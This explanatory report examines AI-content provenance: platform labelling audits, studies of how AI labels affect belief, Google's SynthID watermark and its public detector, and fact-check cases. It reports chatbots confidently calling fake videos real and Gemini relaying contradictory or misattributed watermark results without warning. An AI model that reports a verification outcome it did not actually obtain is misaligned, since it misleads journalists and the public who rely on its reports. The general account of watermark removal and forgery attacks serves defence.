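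A platform that strips metadata can read it first and show its own label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main promoters of C2PA, told the publication Indicator that many platforms did read the data but sometimes kept the result for internal purposes. To audit the labels, Indicator's staff published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own generator, while Google and Meta often missed material made with their own tools.

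Labels could also come too late. YouTube used the hidden mark in Sora clips to add a small label, but dozens of clips had no label or received it only after a delay, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). The report also describes an unlabelled TikTok video with what sounded like Donald Trump berating his cabinet. More than three million people viewed it within days. If a platform labels such a video a week later, many people will already have seen it without the label.

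Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with better results for OpenAI's files. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI images and videos in the test, according to *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, a standards body for news metadata. Pinterest, however, recognised OpenAI's version of the C2PA metadata but not Google's, and three platforms missed some Meta AI images that Instagram had recognised, apparently because Meta recorded their origin in a different metadata field. AI companies do not all record origin in the same way, so a platform has to look for each variant.

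### What remained without the logo

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots could recognise Sora clips. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) generated 20 videos that promoted false claims, and made a second copy of each without the logo. They asked three chatbots two questions about every clip, whether it was real and whether AI had generated it. Each chatbot gave 40 answers about the clips with the logo and 40 about those without it. They counted a refusal to answer as a failure.

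| Chatbot | Failures with the logo | Failures without the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 0% | 78% |

The chatbots mostly relied on the logo, as a person would, and cited it as evidence in most tests of the marked videos. Grok, however, mistook one clip for a report from "Sora News", which does not exist. Without the logo, the chatbots often confidently said the fakes were real. The sample was small and contained only false news stories, so the percentages may not apply to other videos. But the gap between the results with and without the logo is too large to be due to chance.

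ChatGPT's result matters most because OpenAI had tools that could supposedly trace Sora videos. Felix acknowledged that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated. The search tools may have worked well, but they did not help members of the public who asked ChatGPT about a Sora video. Gemini, by contrast, recognised all five Google-made images after the testers had removed their visible marks. Google attributes this to its hidden watermark, and had not extended the check to other companies' output.

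OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the developer version to end on 24 September, according to its notice *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A spokesperson cited demand for computing power and a shift towards robotics research, as Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported, so the failures of the marks do not seem to have been the reason. OpenAI also said that it would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. Clips in circulation keep whatever marks they still have, but if the search tools depend on stored copies, the deletion could disable the only layer that uploaders could not remove from the file.

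### Whether viewers notice a label

A visible mark works only if viewers understand it, and OpenAI published no test of how people understood its logo. The main experiments of 2025 and 2026 used plainer labels, such as the words "AI-generated" on a picture. These are easier to understand than a brand name, so the results probably overstate how well the Sora logo works.

Viewers notice well-designed labels. Participants in the interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025) liked TikTok's single line of text and found it easier to understand than YouTube's longer explanation in the description. One participant on a phone wanted a rotating label to stay still. That label was a line of text in an app rather than a drifting logo, but motion that makes a mark harder to crop may also make it harder to read. Blind and low-vision participants often missed the labels. A logo that exists only in the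 pixels is presumably worse for them, because a screen reader has no text to read.

In an experiment by the research company MediaScience, described in TV Technology's *Study*, a disclaimer during the first three seconds of video advertisements made viewers more aware that AI had been involved. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how much they liked the advertisement or remembered the brand. This suggests that people can notice a label without changing their response to the content, but it was an industry study, and viewers of an advertisement have little reason to care whether the scene really happened.

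### Whether labels change belief

Labels slightly reduce belief in posts with misleading images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers or journalists had already exposed. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is a typical distance from the average answer. If the answers follow a bell curve, this would move an average viewer to about the 44th percentile of people who saw no label. A "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 SD. In the second experiment, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34 SD.

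Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. The experiments date from late 2023, when fewer people had experience with generated images. All the pictures were AI-generated and misleading, so the study could not show whether the labels made viewers more discerning or just more suspicious.

A later study, *Implied Authenticity Effect*, included real photographs. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six AI-made or AI-altered images and six genuine news photographs, and asked whether the event in each one had taken place. An "AI-generated" label reduced perceived authenticity by 0.27 SD, and a "Misleading" label reduced it by 0.28 SD. Participants seem to have treated either label as a general signal for caution.

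That is a problem when an AI-generated picture illustrates a true story. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, half with AI-generated images and half with human-made ones. Half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and the third saw labels with errors. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

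| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More correct |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | False | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | True | No significant difference |

The benefit was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Sensitivity (d′, the measure used in the banknote experiments) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Both scores are poor, and the difference was only just significant. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for "false", although it only indicates how the image was made.

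Viewers who believe a warning may still be influenced by what they watch. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a fictional official apparently admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, meaning that software had faked what the person appeared to say or do. Unlike a small logo, this warning was impossible to miss, and it came before the video rather than during it.

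In the second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning thought the official was guilty because of the video. With the specific warning, 47.1% still did, compared with 10.4% of a control group for whom background noise covered the confession. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty. On average, all those who saw the warning rated his guilt 0.96 SD higher than the control group did, which is a large difference.

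The scenario may exaggerate the effect. The official was fictional, so a participant could accept that the video was fake and still treat the bribe as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their third experiment has the same limitation because it used another fictional character, a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also found, in two further experiments, that a specific warning only partly reduced a deepfake's influence on judgements of guilt. In a survey of 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that labels did not make written AI-generated messages less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*).

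### Unlabelled fakes and mislabelled real footage

If some videos carry a logo, viewers may come to trust the ones without it. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this effect with images. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. The increase was statistically significant for genuine photographs, where it was harmless because the events had happened. It was smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images, but the study was too small to establish whether labels make people trust those images more.

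On the study's scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.091, while exposure to labels raised that of each unlabelled image by about 0.019. If unlabelled fakes receive this full increase, which is a pessimistic assumption, a rough calculation suggests that labelling would increase overall belief in fakes only if platforms labelled fewer than about 17% of them. At the 33% that Indicator first measured, labels would still reduce it. However, this calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful, and the people who remove marks are likely to be those with the most harmful videos.

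Höltervennhoff and colleagues found stronger evidence of misplaced trust, but for human-made pictures. When labels were present, people more often believed false claims paired with an ordinary photograph, such as an old picture in a misleading context. People also did worse on false claims with AI images when some labels were missing than when all were present, but this could be because the missing labels falsely reassured them or simply because they didn't see a warning.

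A false label on real footage can also do damage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 89.7% of people who saw the genuine recording of the actor thought the official guilty because of it, but only 65.8% did after a warning that wrongly called it a deepfake. This is consistent with *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), in which viewers' brain and eye responses to faces followed the label when it contradicted the true source. With the vegan influencer, however, the false warning reduced the corresponding share only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the difference in average ratings was not significant. A forged Sora logo is a weaker signal than a written warning, so it would probably persuade fewer people, but someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording may need to make only some viewers doubt it.

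## Gemini images: an optional visible mark and a compulsory hidden one

Google's chatbot Gemini normally puts a small sparkle-shaped logo on the pictures it generates. Since August 2026 users have been able to switch off the logo, but they cannot switch off SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google adds to the pixels. The file can also carry signed C2PA metadata. Most people who saw a Sora video could check only its logo, which free tools erased within seconds. Google has put most of its effort into the hidden mark, so verification depends heavily on how well that mark survives and who can read it.

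### How SynthID marks a picture

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, released a test version of SynthID to a limited number of cloud customers in August 2023, as Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, announced. Google has since extended it to video, audio and text. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, give the fullest account of the version for pictures. It works in five steps:

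1. A generative model produces a picture with no mark.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. The changes depend on the picture and can carry a short hidden message, called the payload.
3. People crop, compress or otherwise edit the picture as they share it.
4. A detector, another neural network, examines the edited picture without access to the original. It produces a score for the presence of the mark and can separately try to read the payload.
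5. Software compares the score with a threshold and reports whether it found the mark.

DeepMind's engineers train the encoder and the detector to work as a pair. Leaving the payload aside, they look for the pair that solves this problem:

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder and g is the detector. τ stands for a random alteration such as a crop, and E for the average over many pictures and alterations. The penalty ℓ is high when the detector misses a mark in an altered picture (the correct answer is +1) or reports a mark in a picture that was never marked (the correct answer is −1). The condition on the right limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. d measures the difference, and ε is the most the engineers will accept.

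A larger ε would make the mark easier to find, but people might see it. Gowal and colleagues note that robust marking with a long payload would be trivial if the mark did not have to be invisible. Their other goals also compete. The mark has to survive everyday editing, resist attackers and carry enough information to identify its source. It should add less than 10% to the time needed to generate a picture. The detector has to be fast too, because Gowal and colleagues expect websites and search engines to run it far more often than the encoder.

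The engineers put picture quality first because the teams that build generative models will not accept a watermark that spoils the results. During development, they compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted to be right between 40% and 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some rival methods build the mark into the process of generation, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the detector to a particular model. DeepMind adds the mark afterwards, so one system can cover all of Google's current and future models. But the encoder then has to alter a finished picture, and some pictures, such as black-and-white photographs, pixel art and logos with a few flat colours, leave little room for hidden changes. Gowal and colleagues say that SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery, but they also mention the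 option of leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked. The hidden mark is compulsory in that users have no say in it, but a few pictures may still go without it.

### Missed marks and false alarms

Heavy editing lowers the detector's score for a marked picture, and a few unmarked pictures score high by chance. If Google raises the threshold, the detector makes fewer false alarms but misses more marks.

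Gowal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by comparison with pictures whose status is known. They run the detector on n unmarked pictures and calculate, for each new picture:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If n is 9,999 and four of these pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If Google accepts a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the software reports a mark. That rate is guaranteed only while the comparison pictures resemble the ones that people submit. With 9,999 comparison pictures, p can't fall below one in 10,000, so a limit of one in a million would need about a million unmarked pictures.

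The software can make the same comparison with pictures that do carry the mark, and abstain when the two results don't settle the question. Google's public detector, however, reports only "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). A doubtful case presumably falls under "not detected".

Google describes false alarms from this detector as very rare, but its documents give no error rates. Google says people make about a million SynthID checks a day. If half of the checked files had no mark and the false alarm rate were 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag 500 files a day. In October 2026, Google updated the detector after the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found that it had flagged five apparently real pictures.

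### Robustness to everyday editing

The best published figures describe SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. The version in Gemini may perform better or worse. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven other watermarks on 10,000 ordinary photographs, applying 30 common alterations, including crops, rotations, filters, added text and compression, sometimes several at once. They set every detector to wrongly flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest alterations. The table gives the share of marks each detector found.

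| Alteration | SynthID-O | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 types, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

At the greatest strength, SynthID-O missed about 28 marks in 10,000, compared with 1,663 for the next-best system. It also caused the smallest increase in visible flaws when people rated 1,000 generated pictures for each system, with and without the mark.

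These are Google's own tests, and the comparison may favour SynthID. The team chose the alterations by hand and considers a complete list of them key to building the system. Developers of some rival marks had ignored small rotations or mirror images, so their detectors were not prepared for those edits. That is a fair criticism of the rivals, since anyone with a phone can flip a picture, but the results are weaker evidence of how SynthID handles edits that DeepMind's team also overlooked. The photographs also came from a standard research collection, which contains few of the flat or colourless pictures that are hardest to mark.

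The payload is more fragile than the mark itself. SynthID-O can store 136 bits in a picture, but under the harshest combinations of edits, the detector read 89.46% of them correctly, leaving about 14 wrong. Error-correcting codes, which the team left out of this test, would repair some of the damage. Still, a detector may find a mark with high confidence but fail to identify which company's model made the picture.

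Outside evidence is less systematic. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) similarly describes the mark as robust, but its full headline adds that the mark does not solve AI misinformation. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that the detector missed the mark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated picture. This is only one case, but no special software was needed to cause the failure. SynthID still compares well with a competitor. According to EBU, Reuters found in July that Meta's new detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI-generated images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

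### What happens to each layer

The logo, the watermark and the metadata are in different places, so the same edit affects them differently. This table lists the usual results, and those for the visible mark mostly follow from its position.

| Edit | Visible mark | SynthID | C2PA metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Lost if the crop cuts it off | Usually survives, unless little of the picture is left | Lost unless the editing software preserves it and records the change |
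| Compression | Usually stays readable | Survives moderate compression; heavy compression weakens it | Often lost when a website processes the file |
| Screenshot | Stays if it is in the frame | Usually survives | Lost |
| Regeneration by another AI model | May be distorted or disappear | May be washed out | Lost, though the new model may attach its own |

Google does not rely on metadata alone because a screenshot discards all of an image's metadata but copies its pixels, along with the watermark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* advises people checking a screenshot to crop tightly around the picture and not to upload a collage.

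Regeneration, in which another model generates a new, similar picture, is the most serious threat because it can affect all three layers at once. The new pixels need not contain the old pattern. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID against weak, readily available models of this kind and made it robust to them, but they do not promise the same for powerful ones. If the second model also uses SynthID, the new picture will carry a fresh mark, so wider adoption leaves fewer convenient models for removing the mark this way.

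The watermark is also a poor guide to how much of a picture is artificial. Google's notice for a positive result covers both AI-generated and AI-edited files. A genuine photograph can acquire the mark when its owner uses an AI tool to tidy the background. The metadata could show whether AI generated the picture or only edited it, but a screenshot would remove the metadata and leave the watermark.

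### Deliberate attacks

Gowal and colleagues distinguish attackers by their goals and how much they know. Some want to remove the mark and others want to forge it, for instance to make it seem that a company generated something it did not. Either kind may first try to copy the encoder or detector, discover secret keys or alter the payload.

An attacker with the full software has the best chance of defeating the watermark, because they can study exactly what the detector responds to. Someone who can only submit pictures and see the detector's results learns much less. Having both the marked and unmarked versions of a picture helps greatly, because the difference between them is the watermark, but Google's users never receive the unmarked version.

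The DeepMind team aims to make attacks by people without the software too expensive to carry out on a large scale, but it does not claim perfect security. It trains the detector on some deliberately misleading pictures. It also makes each watermark depend on its picture, so that a forger cannot simply copy it from one image to another. Sora's logo lacked this protection, so anyone could paste it onto any clip. To guard further against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest also requiring a picture to match an entry in a database of fingerprints of generated pictures. Storing fingerprints for billions of pictures is expensive, and chance matches become more common as the database grows, so a company might keep each fingerprint only for a limited time.

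In April 2026 a claim that SynthID had been reverse-engineered attracted attention, but Google denied it. The EBU notes that people have built tools that supposedly remove the mark. Outsiders can't easily assess such claims, because a tool that works on one picture may fail on the next, and Google can change the detector.

The encoder is harder to fix than the detector. Google can update the detector at any time, as it did after Full Fact's investigation, whereas cash machine operators needed months to adapt to a new euro note. But Google cannot replace the watermarks on pictures that people have already saved and shared. The detector must keep recognising old versions of the watermark, so attackers can still exploit a weakness in any of them. The euro area has a milder form of this problem because its central banks are gradually withdrawing first-series notes.

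### The visible mark becomes optional

On 14 August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that the hidden SynthID mark would stay when a user removed the visible one. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* also said that images would still be flagged as AI. Park (2026) described the change in *Google Lets Users Hide AI Watermarks on Generated Images* as part of a wider effort to let users control how prominent AI is. At about the same time, Google let users of its health app hide AI-written guidance.

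One practical argument for the change is that a logo is a nuisance to someone making a slide or an advertisement. Another is that it does little to stop people who want to deceive. DeepMind's researchers had already written in 2025 that deep learning had made visible watermarks ineffective, citing work by Dekel and colleagues on stock photographs. If dishonest users erase the logo, the people who keep it are mostly those who don't intend to deceive.

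The logo is also useful when nobody intends to deceive. A picture made as a joke can lose its context when someone else shares it, and a visible mark warns later viewers that it is AI-generated. The joke's maker had no reason to remove that mark. Young and colleagues value visible labels for this kind of harmless use. With the new setting, the maker can turn the logo off without a removal tool and without thinking about who might see the picture later. In banknote terms, Google has made the visible level-one mark optional and kept the hidden level-two mark, so people who rely on their eyes have nothing to check when the logo is off.

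Platform labels could fill the gap, but Indicator's first audit suggests they are a poor substitute, since Google often failed to label material made with its own tools. Anyone who wonders about a picture and knows how can still check for the hidden mark, but many viewers will never be suspicious enough to try.

OpenAI has gone further with its images. According to its help pages, it puts C2PA metadata and SynthID on supported images but adds a visible mark only if the user asks for one in the prompt. Its Sora videos had a logo unless the user paid to avoid it. Whether an image from Google or OpenAI has a visible mark now depends on the user's choice.

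*Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) argues that watermarks and detectors may leave people worse off by creating false confidence in whatever seems genuine. The experiments with labelled images give this some support, since labels slightly raised people's trust in unlabelled pictures. The small logo that appears on only some Gemini pictures could plausibly have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have measured it.

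### One watermark for several companies

Until 2026, SynthID was of little use for pictures made outside Google. In May, Google announced that OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the speech company ElevenLabs would adopt it (Tech Newsday, *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, 2026). By then, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. By October, the number of marked images and videos had reached 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

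When Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October, it said that support for Apple's models would come "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Three weeks later, Apple's iOS 27.2 added the SynthID watermark to pictures from the Image Playground app and to some AI-edited photos (Chawake, 2026, *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*).

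A shared watermark makes checking simpler. If every company had its own, a journalist would have to try a picture in one detector after another, and a platform would have to run them all. With a shared watermark, the payload can still identify the company. Google and OpenAI both used SynthID, but for several months people got little benefit from the common technology because Gemini recognised only Google's marks and OpenAI's website recognised only OpenAI's. Gemini could therefore give a negative answer about a ChatGPT picture that carried the watermark.

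The public detector removed most of this confusion. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The list on its front page does not include ElevenLabs, despite the announcement in May. The site also carries a notice that it "is not a general AI detector". Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have their own watermarks and detectors, and many open-source models add no mark.

Unmarked material can instead be checked for accidental traces of AI generation. Nvidia launched a tool for this in newsrooms in summer 2026, and the EBU had mixed results with the trial version. Gowal and colleagues consider such tools less reliable than watermarks. They add that even a perfect one would show only that a picture was AI-generated, not which model made it.

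Sharing also creates security risks. A company that applies the watermark itself has both the original and the marked version of every picture, which is the information that would help an attacker most, so Google has to trust its partners to protect it. A successful attack on a common system could also affect several companies' pictures. Gowal and colleagues are especially wary of releasing the software openly while related versions are in use elsewhere, because an attacker could practise on the open version.

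### From secret detector to public website

Brand owners usually tell few people about their hidden marks, and central banks don't disclose the details of level-three banknote features. Guilin Pharmaceutical's confidential features did not help the patients who bought fake malaria tablets. Google, by contrast, has always been open about SynthID's existence, but it has withheld the software and, for the first few years, access to the detector.

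In the terms that Young and colleagues use, SynthID began close to a private watermark, became a restricted one and is now largely public:

- In 2023 Google offered marking and identification to selected cloud customers.
- In 2025 it let journalists, media professionals and researchers test a website for checking files. Google's *SynthID Detector* explained that this site highlighted the parts of a file most likely to carry the mark.
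- Late that year, Google brought image checks to all users of the Gemini app. It added them to its search tools and the Chrome browser in 2026.
- On 7 October 2026 it opened the website to everyone, in an announcement by DeepMind's Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

The website has an advantage over Gemini as a checking tool because it only reports on the watermark. Gemini looks for the watermark and then adds its own reasoning, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, so a reader has to separate the watermark result from that reasoning. Gemini can also make mistakes. Lead Stories (2026) caught it confusing the results of different checks in one chat, a fault that Google said it had fixed in July.

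Google had been cautious about opening the detector because an attacker could keep altering a picture and resubmitting it until the result changed. In May 2026 it still had no public API, which would let other software submit files automatically. Whitwam, in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, explained that making scans too easy to run could help people circumvent the mark, and that Google was preparing an API for trusted business partners.

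The public website reflects the same concern. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and can check only a limited number of files a day. The terms forbid automated bulk checks. Rijo reports that Google deletes each file after returning the result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. The signature could help Google notice a user who submits many slightly different versions of one picture, though it may have another purpose. For images, the version for testers also showed where it found a mark. The website now shows only whether it found one, which gives an attacker less information.

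These limits probably protect the watermark as a whole better than they protect any one picture. A daily limit slows down anyone developing a general removal method, which may take thousands of answers, but it still allows the handful that may be enough to disguise one fake photograph of a politician. Using several accounts would help in either case. OpenAI offers an API for checking its own files, with higher limits for organisations that apply, so the security of the shared system also depends on how carefully OpenAI screens its customers.

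The limits also hinder honest users. When Simons (2026) asked Google whether people would be able to check a file without one of the three accounts, the company's representative only repeated that they needed one (*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). A fact-checker with hundreds of pictures from a breaking story cannot automate the checks on the public site.

On balance, opening the detector seems justified. Determined attackers could already submit pictures through Gemini, so the website gave them little new besides access to the other companies' marks. DeepMind had also designed SynthID to withstand people who can see the detector's answers but not its software, which remains private. The public gains more. Once a user has switched off the visible mark, an ordinary viewer can find the watermark only with a detector, and some new laws require developers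 to provide one.

At a million checks a day, checking each of the 180 billion marked items once would take almost 500 years. Most of those pictures and videos never need checking, and platforms may run automatic checks in addition to that million. But individual requests clearly cannot replace labels that people see without asking.

The public detector also creates a risk that a secret one did not. *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026), a Polish critique in iMagazine, warns that deceivers will present a negative result as a certificate of authenticity. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, also cautions that the detector cannot catch every AI fake. Google itself says that a negative result does not rule out AI and that people should look for other evidence before deciding.

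Wider adoption could make this problem worse. In the earlier hypothetical example, half of all pictures were machine-made and 40% of those had a readable mark, so an unmarked picture had a 37.5% chance of being machine-made. If the share with a readable mark rose to 80%, that chance would fall to about 17%. People would then have good reason to trust most negative results, and someone who stripped the mark from a picture could exploit that trust.

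## Disputed pictures checked with the hidden mark

Journalists used SynthID to check disputed pictures well before Google opened its detector to everyone in October 2026. In four cases between June 2025 and July 2026, they compared the watermark with other evidence, such as an earlier photograph or the creator's caption. In two of those cases, the chatbot relaying the detector's result gave contradictory or plainly wrong answers.

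### A reporter in the rain

In June 2025 an eight-second clip spread on Threads, Facebook and TikTok. It seemed to show a television reporter in a yellow raincoat covering heavy rain in Mexico City. In the clip, a motorcyclist falls into a flooded pothole, and she tells the camera, "Oh. Another one is gone." Many commenters asked whether the footage was real.

The clip had a logo in the corner for Veo, Google's video generator. Annie Lab's *False*, a fact-check from a Hong Kong journalism project, points out that anyone can add such a logo to authentic video, so the team looked for confirmation from Google. Google's reverse image search described the clip as "Made with Google AI", but not in every attempt. Annie Lab was also an early tester of the SynthID Detector, which found the watermark in a screen capture of the clip.

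These two results may not be independent, because Google's search feature reads both SynthID and signed metadata and may have found the same watermark. The best independent evidence came from a TikTok account whose name appeared in one version of the video. Its owner, a self-described "AI Content Producer & Creator", had posted the clip on 13 June with a caption that mentioned AI and Veo 3. Annie Lab found no earlier copy. The broadcaster's logos on the microphone and raincoat also did not look authentic.

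### The White House photograph

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, but in her version Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide if Its Own AI Made* (2026) describes what happened when reporters tried to find out whether somebody had used Google's AI to add the tears. They gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Over several hours, they got three different answers:

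1. Gemini answered that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the White House picture and the cropped copy. It identified Noem's version as the apparent original. The Intercept published a story based on this result.
2. After Google said it could not reproduce the result, the reporters asked again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fitted Noem's picture but not the one they had asked about.
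3. Less than an hour later, Gemini answered that a SynthID check had found that the picture was not made with Google's AI, though another company's AI was possible.

Google never explained the discrepancy. Its spokesperson kept asking for the exact wording of the first question, which the reporters had not saved. They had, however, given the company the files and enough information to look for their queries in its logs.

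The reporters had evidence independent of Gemini that somebody had altered the picture. They had Noem's version, and Levy Armstrong's attorney, who was at the scene, told them that she had not been crying. The White House did not dispute the alteration, and a spokesperson replied only that "the memes will continue". The published story's narrower claim, that Google's AI had made the alteration, remained uncertain.

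The Intercept had no easy way to test for the watermark without Gemini, so it could not tell whether the first check had found a mark that wasn't there or the third had missed a real one. The chatbot seems more likely to be at fault than the detector, because a detector should give the same score when the same software examines the same file. A detector's score also could not explain why the second answer described the wrong picture.

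### The same answer for two different files

Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories had a similar problem with a video. Gemini reported a watermark in one chat and no watermark in later ones. In *Warning*, Schenk describes testing the chatbot with files whose origin he knew. He had Gemini generate a picture of a confused robot and animate it, then used a phone to take a photograph and a short video of a confused-looking fact-checker.

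In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked Gemini whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its counterpart and asked again. Two chats began with a real file and two with a generated one. In all four, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. As a result, it reported a watermark in a real photograph uploaded after the robot picture, and missed the one in the robot picture when the photograph came first. Other staff reproduced the fault with different files, and it also occurred when a video followed a picture.

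Each time, an on-screen notice indicated that Gemini was contacting a verification tool. Schenk suspected that the detector's results got mixed up between that step and the written reply. He advised people to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July 2026 Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

The same fault may not explain the White House answers. Gemini's first reply to The Intercept gave different verdicts on different files in a single chat, whereas in Schenk's tests it always repeated the same verdict. But his experiment showed that Gemini could consistently report the wrong result without warning the user.

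### The McConnell hoax and a real photograph

Senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and largely disappeared from public view. In early July, a picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, went viral on Reddit and X. The fact-checker Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it on 8 July. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026), the mark had survived screenshots and sharing across platforms.

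Payne (2026), in the Lead Stories article *Fact Check*, reports that OpenAI's checking tool found the watermark and attributed the picture to OpenAI's tools. Although the watermark used Google's technology, Gemini did not yet recognise OpenAI's marks, so it would probably have given a negative answer.

Payne also listed visual flaws, including tangled tubes, waxy skin, distorted monitors and a blurry hand. He searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no credible outlet reporting that McConnell was on life support. Snopes likewise does not recommend relying on SynthID alone, although it uses the tool in nearly all its articles about fake images because it is convenient.

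On 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of him holding a newspaper, with his wife, Elaine Chao. Social media users called the real photograph AI-generated, partly because the newspaper's text was blurry. McCullough (2026), in the PolitiFact fact-check *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*, tried both companies' tools on it, and neither found a mark.

Those negative results could not rule out a model from another company, so McCullough consulted two forensic experts. They found no sign of AI generation, and one, Matthew Stamm of Drexel University, explained that distance, viewing angle and the camera's compression can blur small text. The newspaper also appeared to match that day's *Washington Post* sports section. The rumours continued, and Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, describes a supposed close-up of the newspaper with sharp but garbled text. AI had invented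 the text, and enlarging the real photograph only produced a bigger blur.

### The watermark, the detector and the chatbot

A check can go wrong in three places, and each calls for a different response.

| Source of the error | What goes wrong | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The developer never added it, or later editing damaged it | Look for an earlier copy and other kinds of evidence |
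| Detector | It misses a readable mark or reports one that is not there | Test it on files of known origin and report errors to the developer |
| Chatbot | It attaches a result to the wrong file or mixes it with a guess | Start a new chat, or use a tool that reports only the marks |

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, gives figures for the first two. He ran OpenAI's checker on 200 pictures from X that had apparently come from its GPT-Image-2 model, and on 200 photographs uploaded to Flickr before mid-2014. The checker found SynthID in 36 of the 55 generated pictures posted on or after 25 April 2026 (65%). It found the mark in none of the 145 posted earlier, presumably because OpenAI had not yet started adding it.

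The other 19 may have been older pictures posted late, come from a different model, or lost their marks. Ali could not check their origin because X had stripped the metadata. A negative result for an older picture is therefore very weak evidence about its origin.

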